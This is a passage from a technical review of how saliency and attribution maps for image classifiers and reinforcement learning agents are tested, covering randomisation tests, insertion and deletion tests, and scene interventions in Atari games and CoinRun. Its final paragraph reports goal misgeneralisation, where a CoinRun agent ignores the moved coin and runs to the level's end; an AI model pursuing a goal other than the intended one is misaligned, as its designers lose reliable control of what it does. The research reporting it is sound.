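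XRAI has the opposite problem, because averaging over segments removes noise. It could score worse than integrated gradients on these tests even if both depended equally on training. This may have contributed to XRAI's poor results in the chest X-ray study, although the study didn't test whether it did.

Binder and colleagues concluded that similarity scores can support a yes-or-no judgement about whether randomisation affects a map, but shouldn't rank methods.

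### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). To reduce noise in the maps, *Smooth MPRT* averages each network's maps over 50 copies of the image with random noise added, then computes the SSIM between the two averages. The SSIM rose strongly for gradient-based methods, which made them look less sensitive to the weights, but barely changed for guided backpropagation.

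This averaging reduced the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise it removes accounts for only a small part of the gap.

*Efficient MPRT* drops similarity altogether. It sorts each map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. The test score is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

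(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

If 90% of the trained map's pixels fall in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.325. If the random map's pixels are split evenly between two bins, its entropy is 0.693 and the score is 1.13. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be more complex.

A histogram ignores where the pixels are, so a test that compares histograms can miss a change in which part of the image is highlighted. Suppose the trained network's map highlights a ball, and the random network's map gives the same scores to an equally large patch of wall. The histograms match, so the test score is zero even though the maps highlight different objects.

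The new test changed the rankings considerably. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient-based methods, reversing the original result. None of the ten methods, which included integrated gradients, was consistently best across four combinations of classifier and dataset. Random maps ranked lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of layer-wise relevance propagation ranked below them. Hedström and colleagues computed integrated gradients with only 20 steps, which may have added noise to its maps.

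They then checked the tests using a reliability score from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives steady results when the image or network changes slightly and different results when the change is disruptive. Each revised test scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by small margins, and no test scored above 0.74. All ten methods responded to randomisation to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no version.

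### The same maps, different verdicts

A similarity score means little without the score that unrelated maps would get. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that finds a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve a classifier's output. The paper compares masks from a trained and a fully random network on 100 ImageNet photographs, using three measures. The last column below gives the values for two unrelated maps whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

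| Measure | SEAMS, trained and random networks | Unrelated even noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.278 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.357 | 0.75 |
| Overlap above a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.33 |

Overlap here is the area both masks select divided by the area either selects. Compared with this noise, the SEAMS masks look more alike on the first measure and less alike on the other two. But even noise is the wrong comparison for masks that select few pixels. If each mask selected a random tenth of the image, the expected overlap would be about 0.05, close to the measured 0.042.

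If randomisation only reverses the sign of every score, the signed correlation is −1 and the correlation of absolute values is 1. The old map still determines the new one exactly, so a signed correlation of −1 should not count as a perfect result. The target should be the chance level, usually zero for signed correlations, rather than the lowest possible value.

Rescaling can also affect SSIM and squared differences. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute score, so one extreme pixel could shrink all the others. If 99 pixels score 1 and one scores 10, this reduces each of the 99 to 0.1. Binder and colleagues divided by the square root of the average squared score, which depends less on a single pixel and would reduce each of the 99 to 0.71.

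Changing the pass threshold can be enough to reverse a test's result. In the 2020 chest X-ray study, a fixed SSIM threshold of 0.5 would have turned both of integrated gradients' failures into passes, while XRAI would still have failed. There is no agreed standard for such choices. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their measures into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

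### A ceiling and a floor

One way to calibrate the scale is to measure how similar maps are when they should agree and when they shouldn't. Valerio and Ticona (2026) did this for six pretrained image networks in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained 25 small classifiers, called heads, on its output. Their ceiling, the correlation between maps from two halves of the 25 heads, ranged from 0.950 to 0.983. Their floor was the correlation between maps of different images of the same class.

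Randomising the head lowered the correlation with the original map to between 0.025 and 0.191. For two of the six networks, the correlation was below the floor. These maps came from Grad-CAM and a related method, not integrated gradients or XRAI.

On the three transformer networks, another attribution method, LeGrad, behaved differently. Randomising only the last block left its correlations between 0.938 and 0.958, even though the predicted class changed for four to eight of the 12 images. The lower layers were still trained, which could explain some of the similarity, but a map that barely changes when the prediction changes explains that prediction poorly. After full randomisation, the correlations fell to 0.122 or less. Valerio and Ticona decided not to use the LeGrad maps.

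The ceiling was probably high because all 25 heads shared the same fixed network. Networks trained separately from the start may agree much less, as XRAI's maps for the two pneumothorax classifiers did. An investigator should therefore measure the ceiling using the same kind of retraining that the map is meant to withstand.

Randomisation can also produce empty maps. For one network, the full cascade did this in eight of 12 images, so Valerio and Ticona couldn't compute a correlation. Counting the empty maps as changed would have made the method look more sensitive than the evidence supports.

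### Passing with pure noise

Random noise generated from the weights passes the parameter test without explaining anything. A program could produce it by seeding a random number generator with the weights, and could also add a constant to every pixel's score so that the scores satisfy completeness.

This program would fail a fidelity test, because removing its highest-ranked pixels would affect the output no more than removing random pixels. Passing the randomisation test therefore doesn't show that a method is faithful. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a modification of gradient times input whose maps lose the object's outline as the weights become random. That removes one known fault, but doesn't show that the highlighted pixels affect the output.

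Fidelity tests also need a random network as a control. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports that maps from a fully randomised ResNet-34 classifier did slightly better than random maps on deletion tests. A map can therefore beat random maps on such a test without reflecting anything the network learned, because the architecture alone can provide a small advantage.

Passing a randomisation test is necessary only in a limited sense. A saliency map that stays the same whatever the weights can't explain what a network learned. But a faithful map doesn't have to change on every image or at every stage of cascading randomisation, and it shouldn't change if the network computes the same function with the new weights.

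### Telling trained networks apart

A random network is an easy comparison, because it can't do the task. People choosing between policies usually have several that perform well, and want to know whether they rely on different things. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, address this harder comparison for models that use tabular data. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside.

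They argue that explanations should differ when such models use different mechanisms and agree when the mechanisms are the same. Comparing every explanation with one fixed correct answer can reward explanations that hide these differences. If several classifiers recognise the same object from different pixels, scoring their maps against a human-drawn outline favours the same map for all of them.

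Their alternative, AXE, tests whether an explanation's top-ranked features predict the model's output. It takes the few features with the largest absolute scores, finds the data points with the most similar values for those features, and uses the model's outputs for those points to predict its output for the original point. AXE rates an explanation higher when these predictions are more accurate. In their experiments, AXE detected every case in which someone had altered a discriminatory model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its use of a protected attribute.

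AXE is designed to exclude a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, so it gives no grounds for preferring different maps for the two agents whose logits differ only in a term for a wall that is always white. This makes it suitable for explaining normal play, but not for finding out what would happen if the wall were black.

Correlated features are a harder problem. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the ball's position could predict an agent's moves well even if the agent relied only on the paddle. A map that wrongly highlighted the ball could then get a high AXE score. Using pixels as features is also difficult because objects move, so the same pixel can show the ball in one frame and the background in the next.

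Greydanus and colleagues came closer to this stricter test for policies with their hint-pixel experiment. They knew in advance which agents had a useful hint, so they could check whether the maps showed that difference.

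## What did the tests find on reinforcement learning agents?

In 2021, Huber and colleagues published what they believed was the first numerical comparison of how faithful different saliency methods are to reinforcement learning agents, followed by a journal version in 2022. They tested five perturbation methods on deep Q-networks, but not integrated gradients or XRAI, so the results are only indirect evidence about those two methods.

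### Five perturbation methods on four games

The agents played Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, the first two very well and the other two badly. These were the methods:

- Occlusion sensitivity slides a patch of one colour across the frame and records how far the chosen action's Q-value drops.
- Noise sensitivity is Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, which combines the changes in all the outputs.
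- SARFA measures how much a perturbation hurts the chosen action in particular.
- RISE hides random parts of the frame many times and credits each pixel with the average Q-value when it was visible.
- LIME divides the frame into segments, blacks out random combinations of them and fits a linear model to the resulting Q-values.

For the parameter randomisation test, Huber and colleagues randomised the network's five layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals for 1,000 frames per game. They measured similarity with SSIM, the rank correlation and the correlation between edge histograms. They also compared the original map with a sign-reversed copy of each new map and kept the higher similarity, so reversing the sign of every value in a map did not count as a change.

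Most of the methods produced maps that depended on the weights about as much as those of the best gradient methods do on classifiers. The exception was noise sensitivity, whose maps hardly changed when the output layer was randomized. To find out why, the researchers changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion sensitivity does, made the maps depend far more on the weights.

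Huber and colleagues think that the original formula picks up a general disturbance of the outputs and not a change in the decision. A short calculation supports this. The output layer multiplies the activations of the last hidden layer by a matrix of weights, W. If blurring a spot changes those activations by d, the spot's score is ½‖Wd‖². Suppose the new weights are independent random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of s², and the game has m actions. Averaged over random draws, the score is then

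½ × m × s² × ‖d‖²

This ranks spots by how much they disturb the hidden layer, which keeps its trained weights. A spot that disturbs it three times as much gets nine times the score on average, whatever the output layer has learned. The change in one action's Q-value is a weighted sum of the entries of d, and new weights can make it positive for one spot and negative for another.

LIME's maps were very similar before and after randomisation on the edge-histogram measure, but not on the other two. Huber and colleagues attribute this to LIME's segments, which are the same for every network and leave hard borders in the map. XRAI's segments don't depend on the network either, so this result is the closest thing to evidence from a policy that XRAI would have the same problem. They tried three segmentation algorithms with LIME, including the one XRAI uses. For 84 by 84 frames, they chose a minimum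 segment size of 4 pixels, compared with XRAI's 20.

### Uncovering the frame

Huber and colleagues measured fidelity with an insertion test. It starts from a fully hidden frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with the pixels the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the output should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve.

They recorded two outputs. One was the chosen action's Q-value divided by its value for the real frame. The other was the action's advantage, here its Q-value minus the average over all actions. These are the average areas when black pixels hid the frame:

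| Game and output | Occlusion | Noise sensitivity | SARFA | RISE | LIME, with XRAI's segmentation algorithm | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
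| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best in this table at finding what mattered for the choice of action, and worse at finding what mattered for the Q-value. In Pac-Man, none of the SARFA maps the researchers looked at marked the score display, which the other methods often highlighted. The score helps predict future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

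The Q-value areas are hard to interpret because a map can score well by producing a strange frame whose value the network overestimates. The curve must end at 1, so an area of 3 suggests that the agent gave some partly uncovered frames much higher Q-values than the real frame. The agents sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher Q-value than the real one.

The result also depended on how the test hid the pixels. When it used random noise instead of black, random maps beat all five methods on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Making the patch grey in the occlusion method raised that method's Q-value area in Pac-Man from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used noise, but lowered it from 3.08 to 0.32, below the random map, when the test used black. A method did well when it perturbed frames in much the same way as the test did. Integrated gradients with a black baseline might benefit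 in the same way from a test that uses black pixels.

These figures are also close to the best case, because Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them using the same insertion test. They excluded any combination that took more than three seconds per map.

### Gradient maps judged by eye

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) give the best-known defence of gradient maps for agents in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They applied plain gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and three of its variants to Q-network and actor-critic agents that played Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game. Plain gradients were too noisy to be much use, while guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps.

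They concluded that Adebayo and colleagues' finding about guided backpropagation, that it works like an edge detector, doesn't seem to apply to policies. But the experiments they list don't support this, because none replaces trained weights with random ones. They judged the maps by eye, and an edge detector would also produce a map that outlines every fish and the oxygen bar.

One comparison by Rosynski and colleagues comes closer to a test. They saved a Seaquest network after 325 episodes, when it had taken about 75% of its actions at random, and compared it with the same design after more than 5,300 episodes. G1Grad-CAM, one of their own variants, gave its most readable maps for the early network and highlighted nothing for the fully trained one. They thought the early maps showed that the network was already learning to recognise objects. An untrained network might have produced similar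 maps, which they could have checked in a few minutes.

Their debugging cases are more convincing. One agent seemed fine because it scored over 3,000 points. The gradients for its advantage looked sensible, but those for its state value were strong and chaotic, which led the researchers to two programming mistakes in that part of the network. In another agent, the gradients from the output were exactly zero because the network had stopped learning beyond its third layer. These maps did reveal something about the weights, which the researchers could confirm by reading the code.

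They also found no visible link between the Grad-CAM maps and the action taken. They had expected the map to emphasise the fish that the submarine was avoiding or chasing, but it didn't.

### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

Most fidelity tests change one frame and measure one output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022), a master's thesis from Hamburg, instead tested the agent over whole games of Breakout. At every step, the program computed a saliency map from the complete frames, deleted the highest-ranked pixels and gave the agent the altered frames to act on. Helmboldt measured the share of pixels that had to be deleted before the agent's score fell to 5% of normal.

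Helmboldt tested eight methods on a weak agent, which averaged 38 points, and a strong one, which averaged 380. The thesis describes integrated gradients but doesn't test it.

| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb segments | 2.0% | 4.6% |
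| LIME, Quickshift segments | Not reached | 1.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | Not reached | Not reached |

Layer-wise relevance propagation did best because it deleted the ball in nearly every frame. Deleting half a per cent of an 84 by 84 frame removes about 35 pixels. SmoothGrad failed even when 10% of the pixels were deleted, since it mostly deleted empty background. Helmboldt suggests that SmoothGrad's added noise fills the empty area where only the ball normally appears, so the network responds to the noise. Integrated gradients with a random-noise baseline passes through similar frames and could have the same problem. On ImageNet classifiers, by contrast, SmoothGrad was among the better methods in Martino and Tschiatschek's comparison, so a ranking of methods on photographs can be badly wrong for a game.

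Deleting the areas that RISE and LIME marked as important removed bricks near the top but left the ball in place, yet the strong agent's performance still collapsed. Helmboldt concluded that the agent relied on those bricks. This is consistent with Beylier and colleagues' later finding that bricks receive a large share of the saliency for Q-networks in Breakout. However, the agent may instead have performed badly because the gaps were in unusual places.

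The order of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. The thesis tested each deletion level with a single game, and the weak agent's score sometimes doubled when pixels were deleted. With scores this erratic, the first drop below 5% can be luck. None of the eight rankings was random, so the thesis also can't show how much deleting a random 1.5% of the pixels would lower the score.

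### A network trained to draw the map

More recent work trains a second network to produce the maps. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisionMask, which outputs one mask for each action. Training rewards a mask if the policy still picks the same action given only the pixels inside the mask, and if it assigns similar probabilities to all actions given only the pixels outside. A penalty keeps the mask small.

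The VisionMask paper compared its method with LIME, RISE, SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' method and an earlier learned method called Explainer, in six environments that included Super Mario Bros. and a driving simulator. It again left out integrated gradients and XRAI. In Super Mario Bros., the policy chose the same action on 95.9% of frames masked by VisionMask, 92.2% with Explainer and 16.9% with either SARFA or Greydanus and colleagues' method.

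VisionMask is trained for almost exactly this measure, whereas SARFA's scores were not designed to be used as a mask. Insertion and deletion are fairer comparisons because they use only the ranking of the pixels. On insertion, VisionMask led by a wide margin in Super Mario Bros., with 67.6% against 49.0% for Explainer, but its lead was often tiny elsewhere. In the driving simulator, it scored 25.8% and SARFA scored 25.6%. On deletion, RISE beat VisionMask in Super Mario Bros.

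The colour used to replace hidden pixels affected the scores here too. The game's background colour gave a better insertion score than black (67.5% against 51.7%), but black gave a better deletion score (16.8% against 20.4%).

Zuo and colleagues report no randomisation test. The standard version wouldn't suit their method, VisionMask, because the trained mask network takes only the frame and the action as input, so randomising the policy wouldn't change its mask for a given action. A fair test would retrain the mask network for every randomised policy.

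### Attribution over training

Beylier and colleagues chose layer-wise relevance propagation as their main method because, they say, its maps are sharper and more concentrated than gradient maps and it takes less computation than perturbation. In their own version of Pong, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps put more than 60% of the total attribution on the background, while layer-wise relevance propagation put most of it on the objects.

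Sharp attribution maps make it easier to add up scores by object, but sharpness isn't evidence that a map reflects what the policy uses. An edge detector run on Pong would put almost all of its score on the objects without using the policy.

The study's design addresses this worry better than its choice of method does. Beylier and colleagues computed maps for the same 50 inputs throughout training, so any change in the scores had to come from changes in the weights. Because such a series starts with an untrained network, following the scores through training amounts to a parameter randomisation test in reverse, with realistic half-trained networks in between.

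In Breakout, the share for the ball and the agent's paddle rose early in training, before the score improved noticeably. The other three methods gave broadly the same changes over time but different absolute shares. For the actor-critic agents, for example, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. A statement such as "the share doubled during training" is therefore safer than "the bricks account for 60%".

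The untrained networks also show a bias toward large objects. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, it got a much larger share of the attribution before any training. Large objects can therefore score highly because of how the method works, and comparing their scores with those from an untrained network shows how large this effect is.

### The missing test

None of these studies tested integrated gradients or XRAI. Dai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to policies but did not put it through a randomisation test, and a search found no study that had. None of the policy studies described here used XRAI.

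This gap in the evidence doesn't count for or against either method. The classifier results suggest that signed scores would change and outlines would stay, but game frames and networks trained on rewards are different enough that an investigator should run the test on the policy itself.

### How to test a policy's maps

The following procedure adapts the classifier tests to a policy:

1. Let the trained agent play, and save a fixed set of inputs from different games. Save the full frame stack and, if the agent has memory, its contents. A randomised agent would play differently and reach other frames, so every network must get the saved inputs.
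2. Choose the attribution target from the trained agent's decision, such as the Q-value of its chosen action minus that of the runner-up. Keep the same two actions for every randomised network, even if that network prefers another.
3. Compute the maps with the same baseline throughout, and check completeness for each network separately. A random network may need a different number of integration steps.
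4. Randomise the layers from the output down, then from the input up, and finally all at once. Draw the new weights from the distribution that the network started with, and repeat with several draws.
5. Compare the maps twice, once with signs and once with absolute values, leaving out pixels that equal the baseline. Keep a separate map for each frame in the stack.
6. Run the controls described below on the same inputs.

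Ten well-chosen inputs may be enough for a first comparison of settings. Huber and colleagues ranked 28 settings of occlusion sensitivity on 1,000 Pac-Man frames and then on small subsets. Ten frames that were important to the agent and very different from one another gave nearly the same ranking as all 1,000, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. That subset was the best of 22 they tried, so another game might need more frames.

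The computation is manageable on a small network. Integrated gradients takes 765,000 backward passes for 100 inputs, with 150 steps per map, five stages of output-first randomisation and ten random draws, including the maps for the trained network. XRAI uses two baselines, which doubles the number of passes, but each frame needs segmenting only once because the segments don't depend on the weights.

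A ball that is still visible after the first stage of randomisation is not a reason to reject integrated gradients, because only the output layer has been randomised and the layers below it are still trained. A Q-value is a weighted sum of the last hidden units plus a constant, so by linearity its integrated gradients map is the same weighted sum of the units' maps. Randomising the output layer changes the weights in that sum but not the units' maps.

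The similarity between maps of different frames is a poor pass mark for games. The chest X-ray study compared maps of different patients to decide how similar two maps could be before a method failed. Two Breakout frames share their walls, score display and most of their bricks, so their maps may be alike for that reason alone, and a method could pass too easily.

Controls give a better idea of what similarity to expect:

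- An edge detector run on the frame shows how much of the map needs no network at all.
- For integrated gradients, multiplying each pixel's difference from the baseline by a random number gives the chance level, as it did for digits.
- For XRAI, random pixel scores with the same segments do the same job.

Suppose XRAI's maps for the trained and random networks have an SSIM of 0.80, and the map from random scores has an SSIM of 0.75 with the trained network's map. Nearly all of the similarity would then come from the segments. If the random scores gave an SSIM of only 0.30, the segments would explain much less of the similarity, and either XRAI or the random network would be giving high scores to the same regions as the trained network.

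The set should also include frames where a correct map ought to change when an untrained network replaces the trained one. Otherwise the task can hide a method's sensitivity, as Yona and Greenfeld showed for classifiers. Frames with a bright object that the trained agent ignores are ideal. The investigator can check that the agent ignores it by painting it out and seeing whether the outputs stay the same. An untrained network will often respond to such an object, so the two maps should differ there.

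### What can replace shuffled labels?

The data randomisation test compares a normal network with one that has memorised wrong labels. Shuffling an agent's rewards is a poor equivalent. If rewards arrive at random, no action is better than any other, and a Q-network can do well by giving nearly the same value to every frame. Its gradients would be close to zero and its map mostly noise, so almost any gradient method would pass the test.

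Imitation gives a closer match. An investigator can save a few thousand frames with the action the trained agent took on each, then train a network of the same design as the agent's to predict those actions. A second network is trained on the same frames with the actions shuffled, until it has memorised them. Both networks fit their training data, but only the first has learned how frames relate to the agent's actions. This tests the attribution method on frames the agent saw, but on newly trained networks rather than the agent itself.

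A different reward is a third possibility, and Beylier and colleagues' experiments with Pong come close to it. They added a second ball, which was worth no points in one version. In another, the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing. They trained 50 agents on each version, and the shares of saliency by object separated the two groups almost completely, scoring 0.97 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). When agents could reach only one of the two balls, they mostly went for the one with the larger share of saliency. The pattern was the same when the researchers swapped the balls' colours and trained again.

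The reward wasn't the only difference between the two versions. In the version where the second ball earned points, it also passed through the opponent's paddle instead of bouncing off. A cleaner test would keep both balls' movements identical and change only which of them earns points. The investigator would train one agent on each version and compute integrated gradients and XRAI maps for both agents on the same saved frames. If the maps reflect what the agents learned, the credit should move from one ball to the other, whereas an edge detector would produce the same map for both agents.

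## Do the maps predict behaviour when the scene is changed?

A map can depend on what an agent has learned and still be a poor basis for predicting what the agent will do in a different scene. The direct test is to use the map to predict how a change to the scene will affect the agent's behaviour, then make the change and watch what the agent does.

### From a map to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues worked out how to do this for Atari games. They found their 46 claims by searching 90 papers that cited methods for making saliency maps of agents. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Some of the explanations were untestable. One paper described a Seaquest agent that noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this.

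Three of the claims came with further evidence, and in each case it agreed with the map. In one case, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. The researchers added a pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it. But people may be more likely to publish tests that support the map, so these three results are weak evidence about the other 43 claims.

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues wrote each one as a chain from salient object to learned representation to behaviour. They then altered the game instead of the picture, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an investigator move the bricks or rewrite the score and then draws a normal frame. The altered scene has to preserve whatever the claim is about. For example, a mirrored tunnel in Breakout is still a tunnel, so if the agent recognises tunnels, the map should highlight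 the mirrored one too.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) tested three claims on actor-critic agents, using plain gradients, Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method and a method that masks one object at a time. It did not use integrated gradients or XRAI.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

In Breakout, the map strongly highlighted a tunnel through the bricks. The highlight faded when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which counts against the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels on one side of the screen. The experiment compared the maps with each other and did not measure where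 the agent sent the ball.

The second game was Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, and one of its tests measured how the agent played. In the maps, the score display was often as salient as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, showed random numbers, froze it, or counted down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly harmed its play. The agent's play therefore did depend on the display, as expected from the maps.

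The maps predicted poorly which changes would reduce the reward. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the display's saliency was between 0.04 and 0.29 for the object and gradient maps, and slightly negative for the blurring maps. Even these weak correlations may be too high, because an early death changed both measures at once. After a death, the analysis set the saliency to zero and kept the reward at its last value.

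The last claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to spot nearby enemies. It was based on the observation that enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. These are the correlations between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, first in a recorded game and then after the researchers moved the enemies. A negative number means nearer enemies were more salient.

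| Enemy | Object maps, recorded | Object maps, moved | Blurring maps, recorded | Blurring maps, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The object maps show no consistent link with distance. (The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would match the paper's p-value of 0.35.) The blurring maps show a link in the recorded game, where all five correlations are negative. That link mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so distance itself was probably not the cause. However, the samples with moved enemies were smaller. Judging from the published figures, the sample for enemy 5 had about 135 frames, compared with 1,000 in the recorded game.

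Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. Their results in Amidar fit that conclusion. The maps pointed to a display worth testing, but the researchers had to run the test to learn how the agent's play depended on it.

### What an intervention adds

Suppose a Pong agent's output depends on two inputs, the ball and the opponent's paddle, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. Here are three networks that combine them differently:

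| Output | Score of ball | Score of paddle | Output with paddle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ball × paddle | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| (ball + paddle) / 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ball + paddle − ball × paddle | ½ | ½ | 1 |

All three networks output 1 in normal play, and with a baseline of zeros they have identical integrated gradients, but they behave differently when the paddle is hidden. The first network fails, while the last works perfectly well with the ball alone. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a similar result for networks in general.

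An intervention can also separate objects that normally move together, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Pong called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Delfosse and colleagues had made the paddle invisible, so the strange picture may have confused the agent. LazyEnemy keeps every object looking normal and removes only the link between the ball's movement and the paddle's.

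An agent can fail in a changed scene merely because the scene is unfamiliar. A useful control is a similar-sized change to something the map shows as unimportant. As a control for recolouring the bricks in Breakout, Beylier and colleagues altered the wall and score display together, so that both changes affected about the same number of pixels.

### A cue planted on purpose

Maps do better when they only need to show which of two agents uses an obvious cue. Greydanus and colleagues gave some agents hint pixels that revealed the expert's move and gave control agents random ones. When training ended after three million frames, every agent scored at least as well as human players in all three games. The blurring maps showed the difference between the two groups.

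Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 15 students chose the agent with the useful hint and 11 chose the control agent. With maps, 8 chose the agent with the useful hint and 18 chose the control agent. Each time, five couldn't tell. With maps, 21 students correctly named the hint pixels as the main source of information for the agent with the useful hint.

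This was an easy test for the maps because the hint was separate from everything else on the screen and the researchers knew where it was. An agent that relies on the wrong object inside the game is harder to detect, as the Pong agents show. The paper also doesn't report what the agents did when the hint was wrong. Seeing an agent follow a false hint would show directly that the hint controlled its moves.

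### Editing the network

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing integrated gradients on a policy by intervention. Its agent plays CoinRun, in which a character runs through randomly generated levels, dodges hazards and collects a coin at the right-hand end. The network has no memory and takes a single 64 by 64 pixel colour image as input. The attribution target is the state value, which here is roughly the agent's chance of finishing the level.

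Hilton and colleagues attributed the value to a hidden layer instead of to pixels. They wrote the network as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is the set of activations in the third of its five convolutional layers. The integration path ran from zero activation to A(x) in ten steps, so the scores add up to approximately V(x) − F(0). They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the layer's 32 channels into a few features, and labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One feature responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

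To test the labels, they edited the network's weights to blind it to one feature at a time. If v is the feature's direction among the channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes any activation along v and leaves the other directions alone. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded the share it failed because of each hazard:

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
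|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to. A map alone could not have shown this, because a feature can respond to buzzsaws without helping the agent avoid them. The last row shows that blinding the network to buzzsaws caused only about 39% as many extra buzzsaw failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

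The article reports no measurable side effects, but when the agent was blind to enemies moving left, it also failed more levels because of enemies moving right, 97 instead of 12. This may be because enemies can change direction.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the labels than for integrated gradients in particular, because Hilton and colleagues did not run the same test on features chosen by another attribution method. Success with a hidden layer also does not guarantee that a pixel map of the same agent would be as reliable.

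The agents' features were also much harder to interpret when training was less varied. Agents trained on only 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of their features interpretable. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed 99% of new levels, and the researchers judged 70% to 96% of their features interpretable. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers stopped collecting them once the trend seemed clear.

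### The right skills and the wrong goal

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent can't learn from training whether the reward comes from getting the coin or reaching the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent this way and then moved the coin. The agent still dodged hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which is when an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

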